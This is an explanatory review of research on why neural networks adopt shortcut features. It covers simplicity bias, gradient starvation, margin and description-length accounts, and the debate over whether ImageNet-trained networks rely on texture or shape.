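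The two studies are consistent if SGD favours whichever feature is dominant. That preference hurts when the dominant feature is a shortcut, such as a coloured patch, and helps when it is the intended feature. No optimiser is therefore safer in general, and someone choosing one to avoid a shortcut would need to know how prominent the shortcut is.

The optimiser is also only one part of the training recipe. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained nine-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 from starting weights of different sizes. With SGD and a low learning rate, all the networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training images, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes left the gap almost unchanged. The gap was 4.3 points with Adam and 4.0 with Muon. A well-tuned SGD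 recipe, with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, removed the gap and reached 94.2% test accuracy.

These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Larger starting weights therefore probably changed the initial function very little and mainly made each training step smaller relative to the weights. Even so, the results are a reason to be cautious about theories that assume tiny steps from small weights. Such theories explain how an order of learning can arise, but practical training recipes use larger steps and can erase much of the starting point's influence.

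## Which of several predictive features a network adopts

When several features of an image predict its label, a network often relies on one and ignores the others, although it could learn them all and combine the evidence. Researchers measure this preference, called the network's cue preference, by building test images whose features predict different labels, such as a waterbird on land, and recording which feature the network's answers follow.

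### Features that predict equally well

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which every feature predicts the label perfectly and the features differ only in simplicity. They measured simplicity by the number of cuts needed to separate the classes. A linear feature needs one cut, because negative values belong to one class and positive values to the other. A five-slab feature has five bands of values that alternate between the classes, so it needs four cuts.

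In one dataset, each example consisted of 50 numbers, one of them a linear feature and the other 49 five-slab features. After training, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the test examples to break its link with the label. When they shuffled the linear feature, the networks' accuracy fell to chance. Shuffling all 49 slab features at once did not change the networks' answers and barely changed their confidence. The result was the same with 249 slab features. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the slabs.

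Pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck gave the same result. The digit matched the vehicle in every training image, and four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy on the vehicles alone. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports a similar preference with ten classes, and some evidence that training erased other features that the random starting weights had passed on. Networks don't always ignore the other feature completely, as Vasudeva and colleagues showed in a test with similar pictures and a few exceptions.

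The preference can even lower in-distribution accuracy. When Shah and colleagues made the linear feature noisy, so that it predicted only 95% of labels, fully connected networks still didn't use the seven-slab features, which predicted every label. The networks got about 95% of new examples right when 100% was possible, and an extensive search over training settings didn't help.

Slabs are artificial, but *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar test with features that people would recognise. The training images were simple drawings in which colour, scale, shape and orientation all matched the label. The test set contained every combination of these features. With three classes, a network that uses only colour scores 100% if the test labels follow colour and 33.3% if they follow shape, because colour and shape agree in a third of the combinations.

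Three architectures, each trained ten times, all relied mainly on colour, with scores close to 100%. The fully connected network and the vision transformer almost completely ignored the other features, while the 20-layer residual network made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. On photographs of faces, all three architectures relied most on ethnicity, as labelled in the dataset, then gender, then age. None of these labels fully explained the networks' accuracy, so the networks must also have used something that nobody had labelled.

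To explain the order of preference, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest version of the residual network that could learn each feature. Colour needed about 1,200 weights, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This ranking matches the order of preference, but a random ranking of four features would have a 1 in 24 chance of doing the same. The measure also shows only what is simple for one kind of network.

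They also tested how stable the solutions were by starting training progressively further from the weights of a network that used shape, scale or orientation. The retrained network eventually switched to colour. Networks that used colour kept using it even after large changes to the starting weights. Solutions based on colour therefore seem to take up more of the weight space, which agrees with the experiments on random weights.

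### Predictivity and availability

Outside such experiments, features rarely predict the label equally well. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how well the feature alone predicts the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input.

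They varied the two independently in artificial data. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, a shortcut feature $z_s$ and an intended feature $z_c$. Each feature $z_i$ follows a bell curve with mean $y\mu_i$ and variance 1, so a larger $\mu_i$ makes it more predictive. The network receives a list of 100 numbers,

$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are fixed random directions of length one. The factor $\alpha_i$ makes a feature louder without adding information about the label. Hermann and colleagues also made features less available by passing them through random non-linear layers, which a network has to undo.

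A good classifier should use both features when each is noisy. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically best classifier and counted as bias only how much more the network relied on the shortcut. When each feature predicted 90% of labels, networks favoured the more prominent one. If the shortcut was prominent enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a stronger bias.

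Linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to create it. The linear models were largely unaffected because the classes in these data overlap. This gives the cross-entropy loss a single best linear solution, whose weights offset any change in a feature's size. If a feature becomes ten times as large, a weight one tenth the size gives the same scores.

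For networks with a hidden layer, Hermann and colleagues analysed very wide networks, whose training resembles a simpler method called kernel regression. In this approximation, a linear network's function has only one component. Making a feature louder can only scale the whole function up or down, and their measure of sensitivity ignores scale, so their proof that linear networks are unbiased says less than it might seem to. A ReLU network has a second, curved component. Changing a feature's loudness shifts the balance between the two components and so changes the function's shape. With $a_i$ for the loudness of feature $i$, the difference in sensitivity between two features has the same sign as

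$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2$$

The network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of loudness and $\mu$. A feature that predicts 85% of labels has $\mu = 1.04$, and one that predicts 90% has $\mu = 1.28$, so the weaker feature needs to be only 24% louder for the network to be more sensitive to it. The formula predicts which feature the network is more sensitive to, but not by how much in practice. The proof also approximates the ReLU network and assumes that each class varies little.

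An image classifier can favour a feature because it covers many pixels. Hermann and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on images of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label, and the network relied more on the colour of the larger shape. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied more on the circle's colour even when that colour was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does. As the background in Waterbirds images became more predictive of the label, reliance on it grew much faster than it would in a statistically optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or removing the background's colour each made the network more accurate when the bird and background predicted different labels.

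Availability also depends on how the input encodes the picture. Suppose every training image shows either a red rectangle or a cyan circle on a black background. A network can compute colour from the pixels with a single weighted sum, since the total of the red values minus the total of the green values is positive for red and negative for cyan. To use shape, it has to find edges or corners wherever the object appears and combine them. A vector format describes the same pictures as text, with one word for the shape and one for the colour. The network then needs to read only one word for either feature, so colour loses its obvious advantage, though both features remain equally predictive. One can't rank colour and shape by availability without specifying the input format and the network.

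Measuring availability in real data is harder than manipulating it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that its measure of availability rose when the shortcut became more strongly correlated with the label, so the measure partly reflects predictivity. The measure could also miss a shortcut when the data contained another that the network learned earlier.

### Gradient starvation

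A feature that a network learns early can also slow the learning of others. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, traced this to the cross-entropy loss. If the network gives an image's correct label the probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score has magnitude $1-p$. Once an early feature has raised $p$, the image therefore contributes less to learning other features. The gradient is 50 times as large at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.99$.

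Suppose a linear classifier is trained on 1,000 images from two classes. The intended feature is $+1$ or $-1$ and always matches the label. The shortcut feature matches the label in 950 images, but its values are ten times as large.

1. At the start, $p = 0.5$ for every image. The total pull towards the intended feature is $1{,}000 \times 0.5 = 500$. The shortcut's contribution to the scores still grows about 90 times as fast, because its size increases both the gradient of its weight and the effect of each change in that weight.
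2. The classifier soon uses the shortcut as well as the shortcut alone allows, which gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 in the 950 matching images and 0.05 in the other 50. The pull towards the intended feature has dropped to $950 \times 0.05 + 50 \times 0.95 = 95$.
3. Half of the remaining pull comes from the 50 exceptions. If the model is large enough to memorise them, and every image reaches $p = 0.99$, the total falls to 10.

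The intended feature predicts the label as well as before, but almost no training error remains for it to reduce. If the shortcut matches all 1,000 labels, the training signal for learning the intended feature fades in the same way, without the network memorising any examples.

Pezeshki and colleagues gave a formal definition for wide networks whose output is nearly linear in their weights. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ the trained network's response to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

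$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

so that strengthening one feature weakens the final response to the other. They proved that this happens with two classes and two weakly coupled features when feature $i$ is the stronger one. As Hermann and colleagues point out, "strength" here combines predictivity with availability.

To counteract starvation, Pezeshki and colleagues replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large scores. This stops the network from becoming very confident from the shortcut alone, so some gradient remains for learning other features. They tested the method on handwritten digits coloured red or green, with the link between colour and label reversed in the test set. Test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%. The network still used colour, but it had also learned more about the digits' shapes.

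This is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks, because even a classifier that combined shape and colour perfectly would have relied heavily on colour. Due to deliberate label errors, shape could predict at most 75% of the training labels, while colour predicted about 85%. Pezeshki and colleagues also tuned the method on the test condition. A better test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to tell blond from dark hair, and blond men made up 0.85% of the training images. A version of the penalty with four tuned settings raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%.

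Starvation isn't always harmful, since neglecting weaker features may also prevent overfitting to them.

### Why a few exceptions may not be enough

Starvation slows learning, but the pull towards the intended feature never disappears completely, so one might expect long training to correct the problem. For a linear classifier that can fit every training image, theory gives the end point. Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss approaches the max-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights that gives every image a score of at least 1 on the correct side:

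$$\min_w \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i) \ge 1 \text{ for every image } i$$

This solution ignores the shortcut in the simplest case, where the intended feature is exactly $y$ and the only other input is a shortcut that sometimes disagrees with it. Any weight on the shortcut would lower the score of the examples where the two disagree. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why classifiers still use shortcuts when the intended feature is perfect.

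One answer is that real intended features aren't single clean numbers. In representations of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, the weights needed to separate the classes grew with the number of images. A classifier can therefore save on weights by using the shortcut for most images and the intended feature only for the exceptions. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions with the intended feature, divided by the size needed to fit all images that way. If the shortcut takes the values $+1$ and $-1$, its weight $w_s$ satisfies

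$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

With $r = 0.04$, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then lowers an image's score by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify any image with a score of 1. When the exceptions are nearly as hard to fit as the whole dataset, $r$ is close to 1 and the upper limit forces the shortcut's weight towards zero.

The other reason networks rely on a shortcut is that training stops too early. Even when the max-margin solution doesn't use the shortcut, early training steps put weight on it. Its share of the score then shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time, so halving that share requires squaring the training time. To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues started with equal numbers of images that followed and contradicted the shortcut, then copied the ones that followed it until they outnumbered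 the others ten to one. The copies don't change the max-margin solution, but networks trained with them relied more on the shortcut.

Large models can also memorise the exceptions to a shortcut. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) analyses a case where the intended feature is noisier than the shortcut. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise only the exceptions, so the squared size of its weights grows with their number, whereas a model that uses the intended feature has to memorise a fixed share of the whole dataset. If exceptions are rare, the shortcut model has smaller weights, and training favours it.

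They also varied model size on real images, using a loss that gave all four groups equal weight. On Waterbirds, the lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, from a model too small to fit every training image. Models large enough to fit them all had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%, although their average error was lower. Without the equal weights, worst-group error was high at every size, so reducing model size isn't enough by itself.

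Even a small model can rely on a shortcut when the intended feature is free of noise. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, trained a linear model with 300 weights on 1,000 examples. One input equalled the label, another was a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time and was ten times as large, and the other 298 were random noise. The model fitted every training example, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut matched only 10% of the labels, even after 50,000 passes through the training data.

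Reaching a score of 1 with the intended feature alone requires a weight of 1, which adds 1 to the squared size of the weights. The shortcut needs a weight of only 0.1, which adds 0.01. A model that relies on the shortcut can use the noise inputs to fit the exceptions, and with enough of these inputs the total stays below 1. Puli and colleagues proved that the shortcut contributes more than the intended feature when exceptions are rare, the shortcut is large and there are many noise inputs. They also proved that a classifier with fewer inputs than examples would use only the intended feature if it had to score every example on the correct side by exactly the same amount.

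Linear models showed little bias in Hermann and colleagues' data because the classes overlapped, which left one best solution that loudness didn't affect. When many solutions fit every example, the one with the smallest weights does depend on loudness, so linear models are not generally safe from shortcuts.

### A price in bits

Marty and colleagues explain the choice of feature by description length instead of weight size. In their theory, a network adopts the rule with the shortest two-part code, which for $N$ training images takes on average

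$$L + N \cdot D$$

bits, where $L$ is the description length of the rule and $D$ is the number of extra bits per label because the rule predicts imperfectly. A simple shortcut has a low $L$ and a high $D$. With few images $L$ dominates the total, and with many images $D$ does. Two rules cost the same at

$$N^* = \frac{L_2 - L_1}{D_1 - D_2}$$

Suppose the shortcut takes $100 + 0.3N$ bits and the intended feature takes $1{,}100 + 0.05N$. A third rule takes $9{,}100 + 0.01N$ bits and also detects the environment, meaning the image's source, such as a particular camera or hospital. Detecting the environment helps because the link between the other features and the label can differ between sources.

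| Training images | Shortcut (bits) | Intended feature (bits) | Rule that also reads the environment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 1,150 | 9,110 |
| 4,000 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 9,140 |
| 50,000 | 15,100 | 3,600 | 9,600 |
| 200,000 | 60,100 | 11,100 | 11,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 300,100 | 51,100 | 19,100 |

The shortcut gives the shortest description of the data below 4,000 images, the intended feature does between 4,000 and 200,000, and the rule that uses the environment does above that. This last rule is the most accurate on images from the same sources, but it can fail on images from a new source. Adding data can therefore first stop a network from relying on one shortcut and later lead it to adopt another.

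Marty and colleagues tested both crossovers with the task of deciding whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. The digit's shape was the intended feature, and its colour matched the label in one environment and was reversed in the other.

For the crossover from shortcut to intended feature, three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour predicted 75% of the labels and shape predicted all of them. For the other crossover, the environments were equally common, which made colour useless by itself, and 15% of the labels contradicted the digit. Each image also had a watermark in its last column of pixels, drawn from 50 random patterns per environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify each image's environment and then use colour to predict every label.

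To estimate $L$ for each feature, they trained networks on data in which they had shuffled all the other features, and used the prequential code. These estimates gave a predicted crossover. They then trained new networks on different numbers of the original images, shuffled one feature at a time in the test set, and recorded how much accuracy fell. The observed crossover was the number of training images at which shuffling the other feature began to reduce accuracy more.

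Across all versions of the task, the correlation between predicted and observed crossovers was 0.976. The networks stopped relying on colour earlier when it was less predictive, and they started using the watermarks later when there were more patterns to memorise. In the watermark experiment, reliance on the digit's shape peaked at an intermediate number of images and then fell.

The agreement is impressive because the theory predicted the outcome of competition between features from measurements of each feature alone. However, those measurements used the prequential code, which measures how many examples this same type of network needs to learn a feature. The theory therefore doesn't explain why some features take fewer examples. The experiments used small fully connected networks with two hidden layers, and features that the researchers could separate and shuffle, which is rarely possible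 in photographs. The theory also predicts an abrupt switch between features, but the networks shifted gradually and mixed features near the crossover.

In Waterbirds, listing the exceptions to the background rule takes about 1,400 bits. By the theory's rough estimate, a perfect rule about the bird would therefore give a shorter total description only if describing it took less than about 1,400 bits more than describing the background rule. Marty and colleagues suggest that earlier training on varied images can shorten the extra description the bird rule needs, because the network already contains part of it.

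### When more data helps

All the accounts predict that a network will rely more on a shortcut that has fewer exceptions or is easier to extract. The description-length account predicts the effect of ease of extraction only because its measure includes the training procedure. If the rule's length is measured without that procedure, increasing a feature's amplitude tenfold changes it by only a few bits.

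They differ more on what happens when researchers collect more images:

| Change to the training set | Gradient starvation | Margins | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger share of exceptions | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| More images, same share of exceptions | Helps if the exceptions become too many to memorise | Helps if the intended feature is clean | Helps at first, but may later favour a rule that reads the environment |
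| More images, no exceptions | No help | No help | No help if the shortcut is simpler |

The middle row depends on whether using the intended feature also requires memorising. In Puli and colleagues' example, the intended feature always takes a weight of 1, while fitting the exceptions to the shortcut through noise takes larger weights as their number grows. With more data, the intended feature should eventually require the smaller weights. In the case that Sagawa and colleagues analysed, the intended feature is noisy, so using it also requires memorising some images. The amount of memorising grows in proportion to the dataset for both features, so adding images doesn't change which one the model adopts, as long as it can still memorise them.

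Shah and colleagues' networks relied on a noisy linear feature even though they had enough examples to learn the slab features, which predict the labels perfectly. This could still be consistent with the description-length account. The linear feature was uninformative for only 10% of examples, so switching to the slabs would save just 0.1 bits per label. A dataset can be large enough for a network to learn the slabs when they are the only predictive features, yet too small for that saving to outweigh their longer description. Training on much larger versions of the same dataset would test this explanation. If the networks never switched, the cause would more likely lie in gradient descent than in the length of the rule's description.

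## Texture, shape and colour: what the tests show

In most of the examples so far, researchers built the competing features into the data, so they knew in advance which ones could predict the label. In ordinary photographs, predictive features occur naturally. An elephant's distinctive outline, wrinkled skin and grey colour each help to predict the label, and since 2018 researchers have disagreed about which of them a network trained on ImageNet uses.

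### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional neural networks), tested this using images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. They began with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 texture pictures, from 16 categories such as cats, elephants, bottles and knives. An elephant texture was a patch of skin, while a bottle texture was a picture of many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four of their test networks classified correctly.

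They then combined the pictures by style transfer, which keeps the layout of one picture but gives it the surface statistics of another. This produced 1,280 images, 80 of which they left out of the analysis because shape and texture came from the same category. The result for each person or network is a ratio called the shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

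Here $n_{\text{shape}}$ and $n_{\text{texture}}$ count the answers that match the shape and the texture. Answers that match neither don't count.

Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their shape bias was 95.9%. Among convolutional networks, shape bias was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Ten other people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore shape and choose the texture.

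Geirhos and colleagues suggested that texture may be a shortcut on ImageNet. As evidence, they cited a modified ResNet-50 that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline. The correct label was among this network's five highest-scoring classes for 70.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

### Training on painted photographs

If texture is a shortcut, removing it from the training data should make a network learn something else. Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet picture the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that local texture no longer predicted the label. On the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, the small-patch network's score fell to 10.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on it reached 79.0%. The ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81%, so the architecture can learn to classify by shape.

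Training on ordinary and stylised images together also made the network more robust to noise, snow and other corruptions. On a standard error score, where lower is better, it got 69.3, compared with 76.7 for ordinary training. Training on stylised images alone gave 77.3, no better than ordinary training.

A third version, which Geirhos and colleagues called Shape-ResNet, was trained on both collections and then further on ordinary ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy was slightly higher than the standard network's (76.7% against 76.1%). However, in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured its shape bias at 22.9%, against 22.2% for the standard network, so a stronger preference for shape can't explain the gain in accuracy.

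### How cropping and blurring change the preference

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked whether shape is harder than texture for convolutional networks to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, once with shape as the label and once with texture. One set of images showed large letters made of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one.

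Data augmentation, the random changes made to training images, had a much larger effect. Standard ImageNet training crops each picture to a random part, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. Such a crop can cut off most of a cat's outline but leave its fur intact, which makes shape a less reliable predictor. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%.

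Random colour changes, blur and noise increase shape bias because they make texture less reliable. Together with larger crops and longer training, they raised the shape bias to 62.2%. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. The architecture mattered less. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention changed the shape bias by only three points.

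Networks that classified images mostly by texture still represented shape. A linear classifier using the output of a ResNet-50's last convolutional layer identified the texture of a conflict image 80.9% of the time and its shape 66.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. So a network that labels the cat with elephant skin "elephant" may still contain a good deal of information about the cat.

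### Removing a feature

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that conflict images can't show which features a network needs to classify ordinary photographs. These images measure cue preference rather than feature reliance, the accuracy a model loses on ordinary images when a feature is removed.

A network can favour texture over shape when they conflict and still recognise objects without texture. Suppose an elephant's texture adds 3 points to the network's score for "elephant" and its shape adds 2, while a cat's shape adds 2 points to the score for "cat". The cat with elephant skin then scores 3 for "elephant" and 2 for "cat", so the network labels it an elephant. But if someone smooths away the skin texture in a photo of an elephant, the 2 points from its shape may still be enough to beat every other class.

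Burgert and colleagues also have three objections to the images and the procedure:

- The textures include colours and pieces of shape. A texture made of many clocks, for example, still contains clock outlines.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which makes texture more available to the network.
- The icons on the answer screen showed outlines, which may have led people to answer by shape.

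For their own test, they took 800 ordinary ImageNet photographs from 16 categories and suppressed one feature at a time. They cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt global shape. To disrupt local shape, such as that of an ear or a wheel, they used a 6 by 6 grid. They removed texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

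| Accuracy retained (%) | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet, another convolutional network | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
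| ViT, a vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| Swin, a later vision transformer | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| CLIP, with a vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 keeps 80% of its accuracy without texture but only 28% without local shape. This suggests that it does not recognise objects by fine texture alone, because the local-shape test uses a 6 by 6 grid of tiles, each about 37 pixels wide, which leaves most of the fine texture intact.

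The 28% probably overstates the network's need for local shape, though. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the category a probability above 0.5. When they counted its top answer instead, the figure rose to 36%, although the ranking of the features stayed the same. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles. In a control experiment with an 8 by 8 grid, drawing these edges on an unshuffled picture cut the standard network's accuracy to 54%, compared with 7% for full shuffling.

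The modern recipe trains the same ResNet-50 for longer, with stronger augmentation, and raises the accuracy retained without local shape from 28% to 62%. Some of this improvement may come from training on similarly damaged images, because modern recipes often erase rectangles from the training images or paste in rectangles from other images. EfficientNet retains only 24% despite its newer training.

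### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five medical and five satellite collections. Shuffling the tiles reduced performance less on these images than on everyday photographs. The medical networks depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which are greyscale. Smoothing away texture reduced performance most on satellite images, where many classes, such as fields and residential areas, are repeating patterns.

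Texture is arguably part of the intended feature for recognising farmland, and colour can be a legitimate diagnostic sign in a stained tissue sample. Strong reliance on either therefore doesn't by itself show that a network has learned a shortcut.

The small effect of removing colour from ImageNet pictures is consistent with Scimeca and colleagues' finding that networks chose colour over shape. Colour predicted every label in their drawings, but it predicts little in everyday photographs, so networks can't rely on it much there. When Burgert and colleagues removed both shape and texture from such photographs, leaving only colour, the networks lost almost all their accuracy.

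### Were the suppressions equally destructive?

Comparing two drops in accuracy is fair only if both operations remove a similar amount of useful information. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that Burgert and colleagues did not ensure this. Shuffling an image's 36 tiles may remove more useful information than smoothing its surfaces.

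They proposed measuring the damage with a Semantic Degradation Index, which doesn't depend on the network under test. A fixed formula first describes each image by the amount of detail at different scales in 21 overlapping regions. A standard statistical method then finds the combinations of these numbers, at most 15, that best separate the 16 categories in the unaltered images. Let $z_i$ be the resulting description of image $i$, $\mu_k$ the average of the $n_k$ images in category $k$, and $\mu$ the average of all images. The separability of the categories is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them:

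$$J = \frac{\sum_k n_k \lVert \mu_k - \mu \rVert^2}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} \lVert z_i - \mu_k \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{suppressed}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

If blurring lowers $J$ from 4 to 3, for example, the index is 0.25. An operation that leaves the categories equally separable scores zero.

Jiang and colleagues suppressed texture with Gaussian blur and shape with grid distortion, which bends the picture smoothly instead of cutting it up. They varied the strength of both effects and compared the results at similar values of the index. All five convolutional networks they tested, including ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, retained less accuracy under blur than under grid distortion. This suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of the earlier conclusion.

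Matching the damage doesn't fully explain the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced both operations. At their pilot-study settings, before any matching, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64% under blur and 72% under distortion. Gaussian blur also softens outlines. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, it preserved edges much less well than the bilateral filter, so some of the accuracy lost under blur may reflect a loss of shape.

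The method that separates the categories can use up to 512 numbers per image but has only 800 images to learn from, so it may fit peculiarities of those images. The index would then count the loss of these peculiarities as a loss of information about the category. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the operations, networks, dataset and features they chose. Their objection to unmatched comparisons is sound, but their ranking holds for blur against grid distortion, not for texture against shape in general.

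### Problems with the conflict images

Kim and colleagues returned to the original test and found that many of its images are hard to read. When they asked people to name both features of a conflict image, the answers were right for 78% of the shapes but only 42% of the textures. People's strong shape bias may therefore partly reflect textures that they couldn't recognise. (Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that many images seemed hard for both people and networks.)

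The ratio does not show how often a network recognises either the shape or the texture. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures has the same shape bias, 80%, as one that identifies 80% and 20%. The test also considers only 16 categories, although the networks choose among 1,000 classes. With all 1,000 available, the average convolutional network's top answer matched the shape of a conflict image 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time, so most answers matched neither.

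Their alternative, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images and shows each feature separately. Ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, appear as white outlines on black. Ten classes with distinctive textures, such as strawberries, appear as rearranged patches from inside the object. A network's sensitivity to a feature is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

where $r_i$ is the rank of the correct label among all 1,000 classes for image $i$. A network scores 1 on an image if it ranks the correct label first and 0.5 if it ranks it second.

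The table compares the two tests for ResNet-50 networks with different training. Adversarial training uses images with small changes designed to fool the network.

| Training | Shape bias on conflict images (%) | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.2 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Modern recipe | 20.5 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary and stylised images | 36.6 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
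| Adversarial, with the largest changes | 73.8 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Adversarial training more than tripled the shape bias, even though the network became worse at recognising outlines. With the modern recipe, the network became much better at recognising outlines, but the shape bias barely changed. The ratio was therefore a misleading measure of progress on shape in both cases.

REFINED-BIAS is better at showing whether a network can recognise a feature on its own, but none of its images combine conflicting shape and texture, so it doesn't measure which one a network follows when they disagree. It also uses different classes for shape and texture, so the standard network's nearly equal scores could change with easier outlines or harder textures. Kim and colleagues validated the benchmark partly by checking that training methods meant to encourage shape raised its shape score, which assumes those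 methods work as intended.

### Which claims survive

The claim about preference holds only in a limited form. Convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training usually classify the 2018 conflict images by texture, whereas people usually classify them by shape. The size of the gap depends on how recognisable and widespread the textures are in those images. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with textures instead of using style transfer, and the networks' texture bias was weaker.

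Convolutional networks can use shape. The same architecture can classify mainly by shape after different training, and even the standard version loses much of its accuracy when shuffling breaks up an object's parts. Preference and reliance are different things, and the modern training recipe shows this most clearly. ResNet-50 trained this way handles shuffled tiles far better, but its preference on conflict images hardly changes.

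Researchers have not yet settled whether ordinary recognition relies more on local shape or on texture. Burgert and colleagues' test favours local shape and Jiang and colleagues' favours texture, but each result depends on the particular way the pictures were damaged. Running the shuffling and the bilateral filter at matched values of the index would separate the effect of matching from the effect of the new operations.

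### Transformers and vision-language models

Vision transformers generally withstand the loss of either feature better than convolutional networks do. In Jiang and colleagues' pilot study, five transformers kept an average of 84% of their accuracy under blur and 84% under distortion, while five convolutional networks kept 68% and 72%. The researchers also used the networks' representations to predict brain activity in people looking at the same pictures, and altering the networks' input worsened these predictions less for transformers.

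Training may explain much of this advantage. ViT kept 64% of its accuracy without local shape, hardly more than a ResNet-50 with modern training. CLIP came closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' test, perhaps because it learned from captions, but the size of its training set, 400 million pairs of images and text, may also explain the result.

Vision-language models, which connect an image network to a language model, tend to prefer shape, but less strongly than people do. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed such models the 2018 conflict images and asked which category best described each one. Shape bias ranged from 53% to 74%, compared with about 60% for a large CLIP model on its own. Most of the models tested against their own image networks differed from them by less than five points, so much of the preference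 probably comes from the image network. Rewording the question could move the shape bias to anywhere between 49% and 72%.

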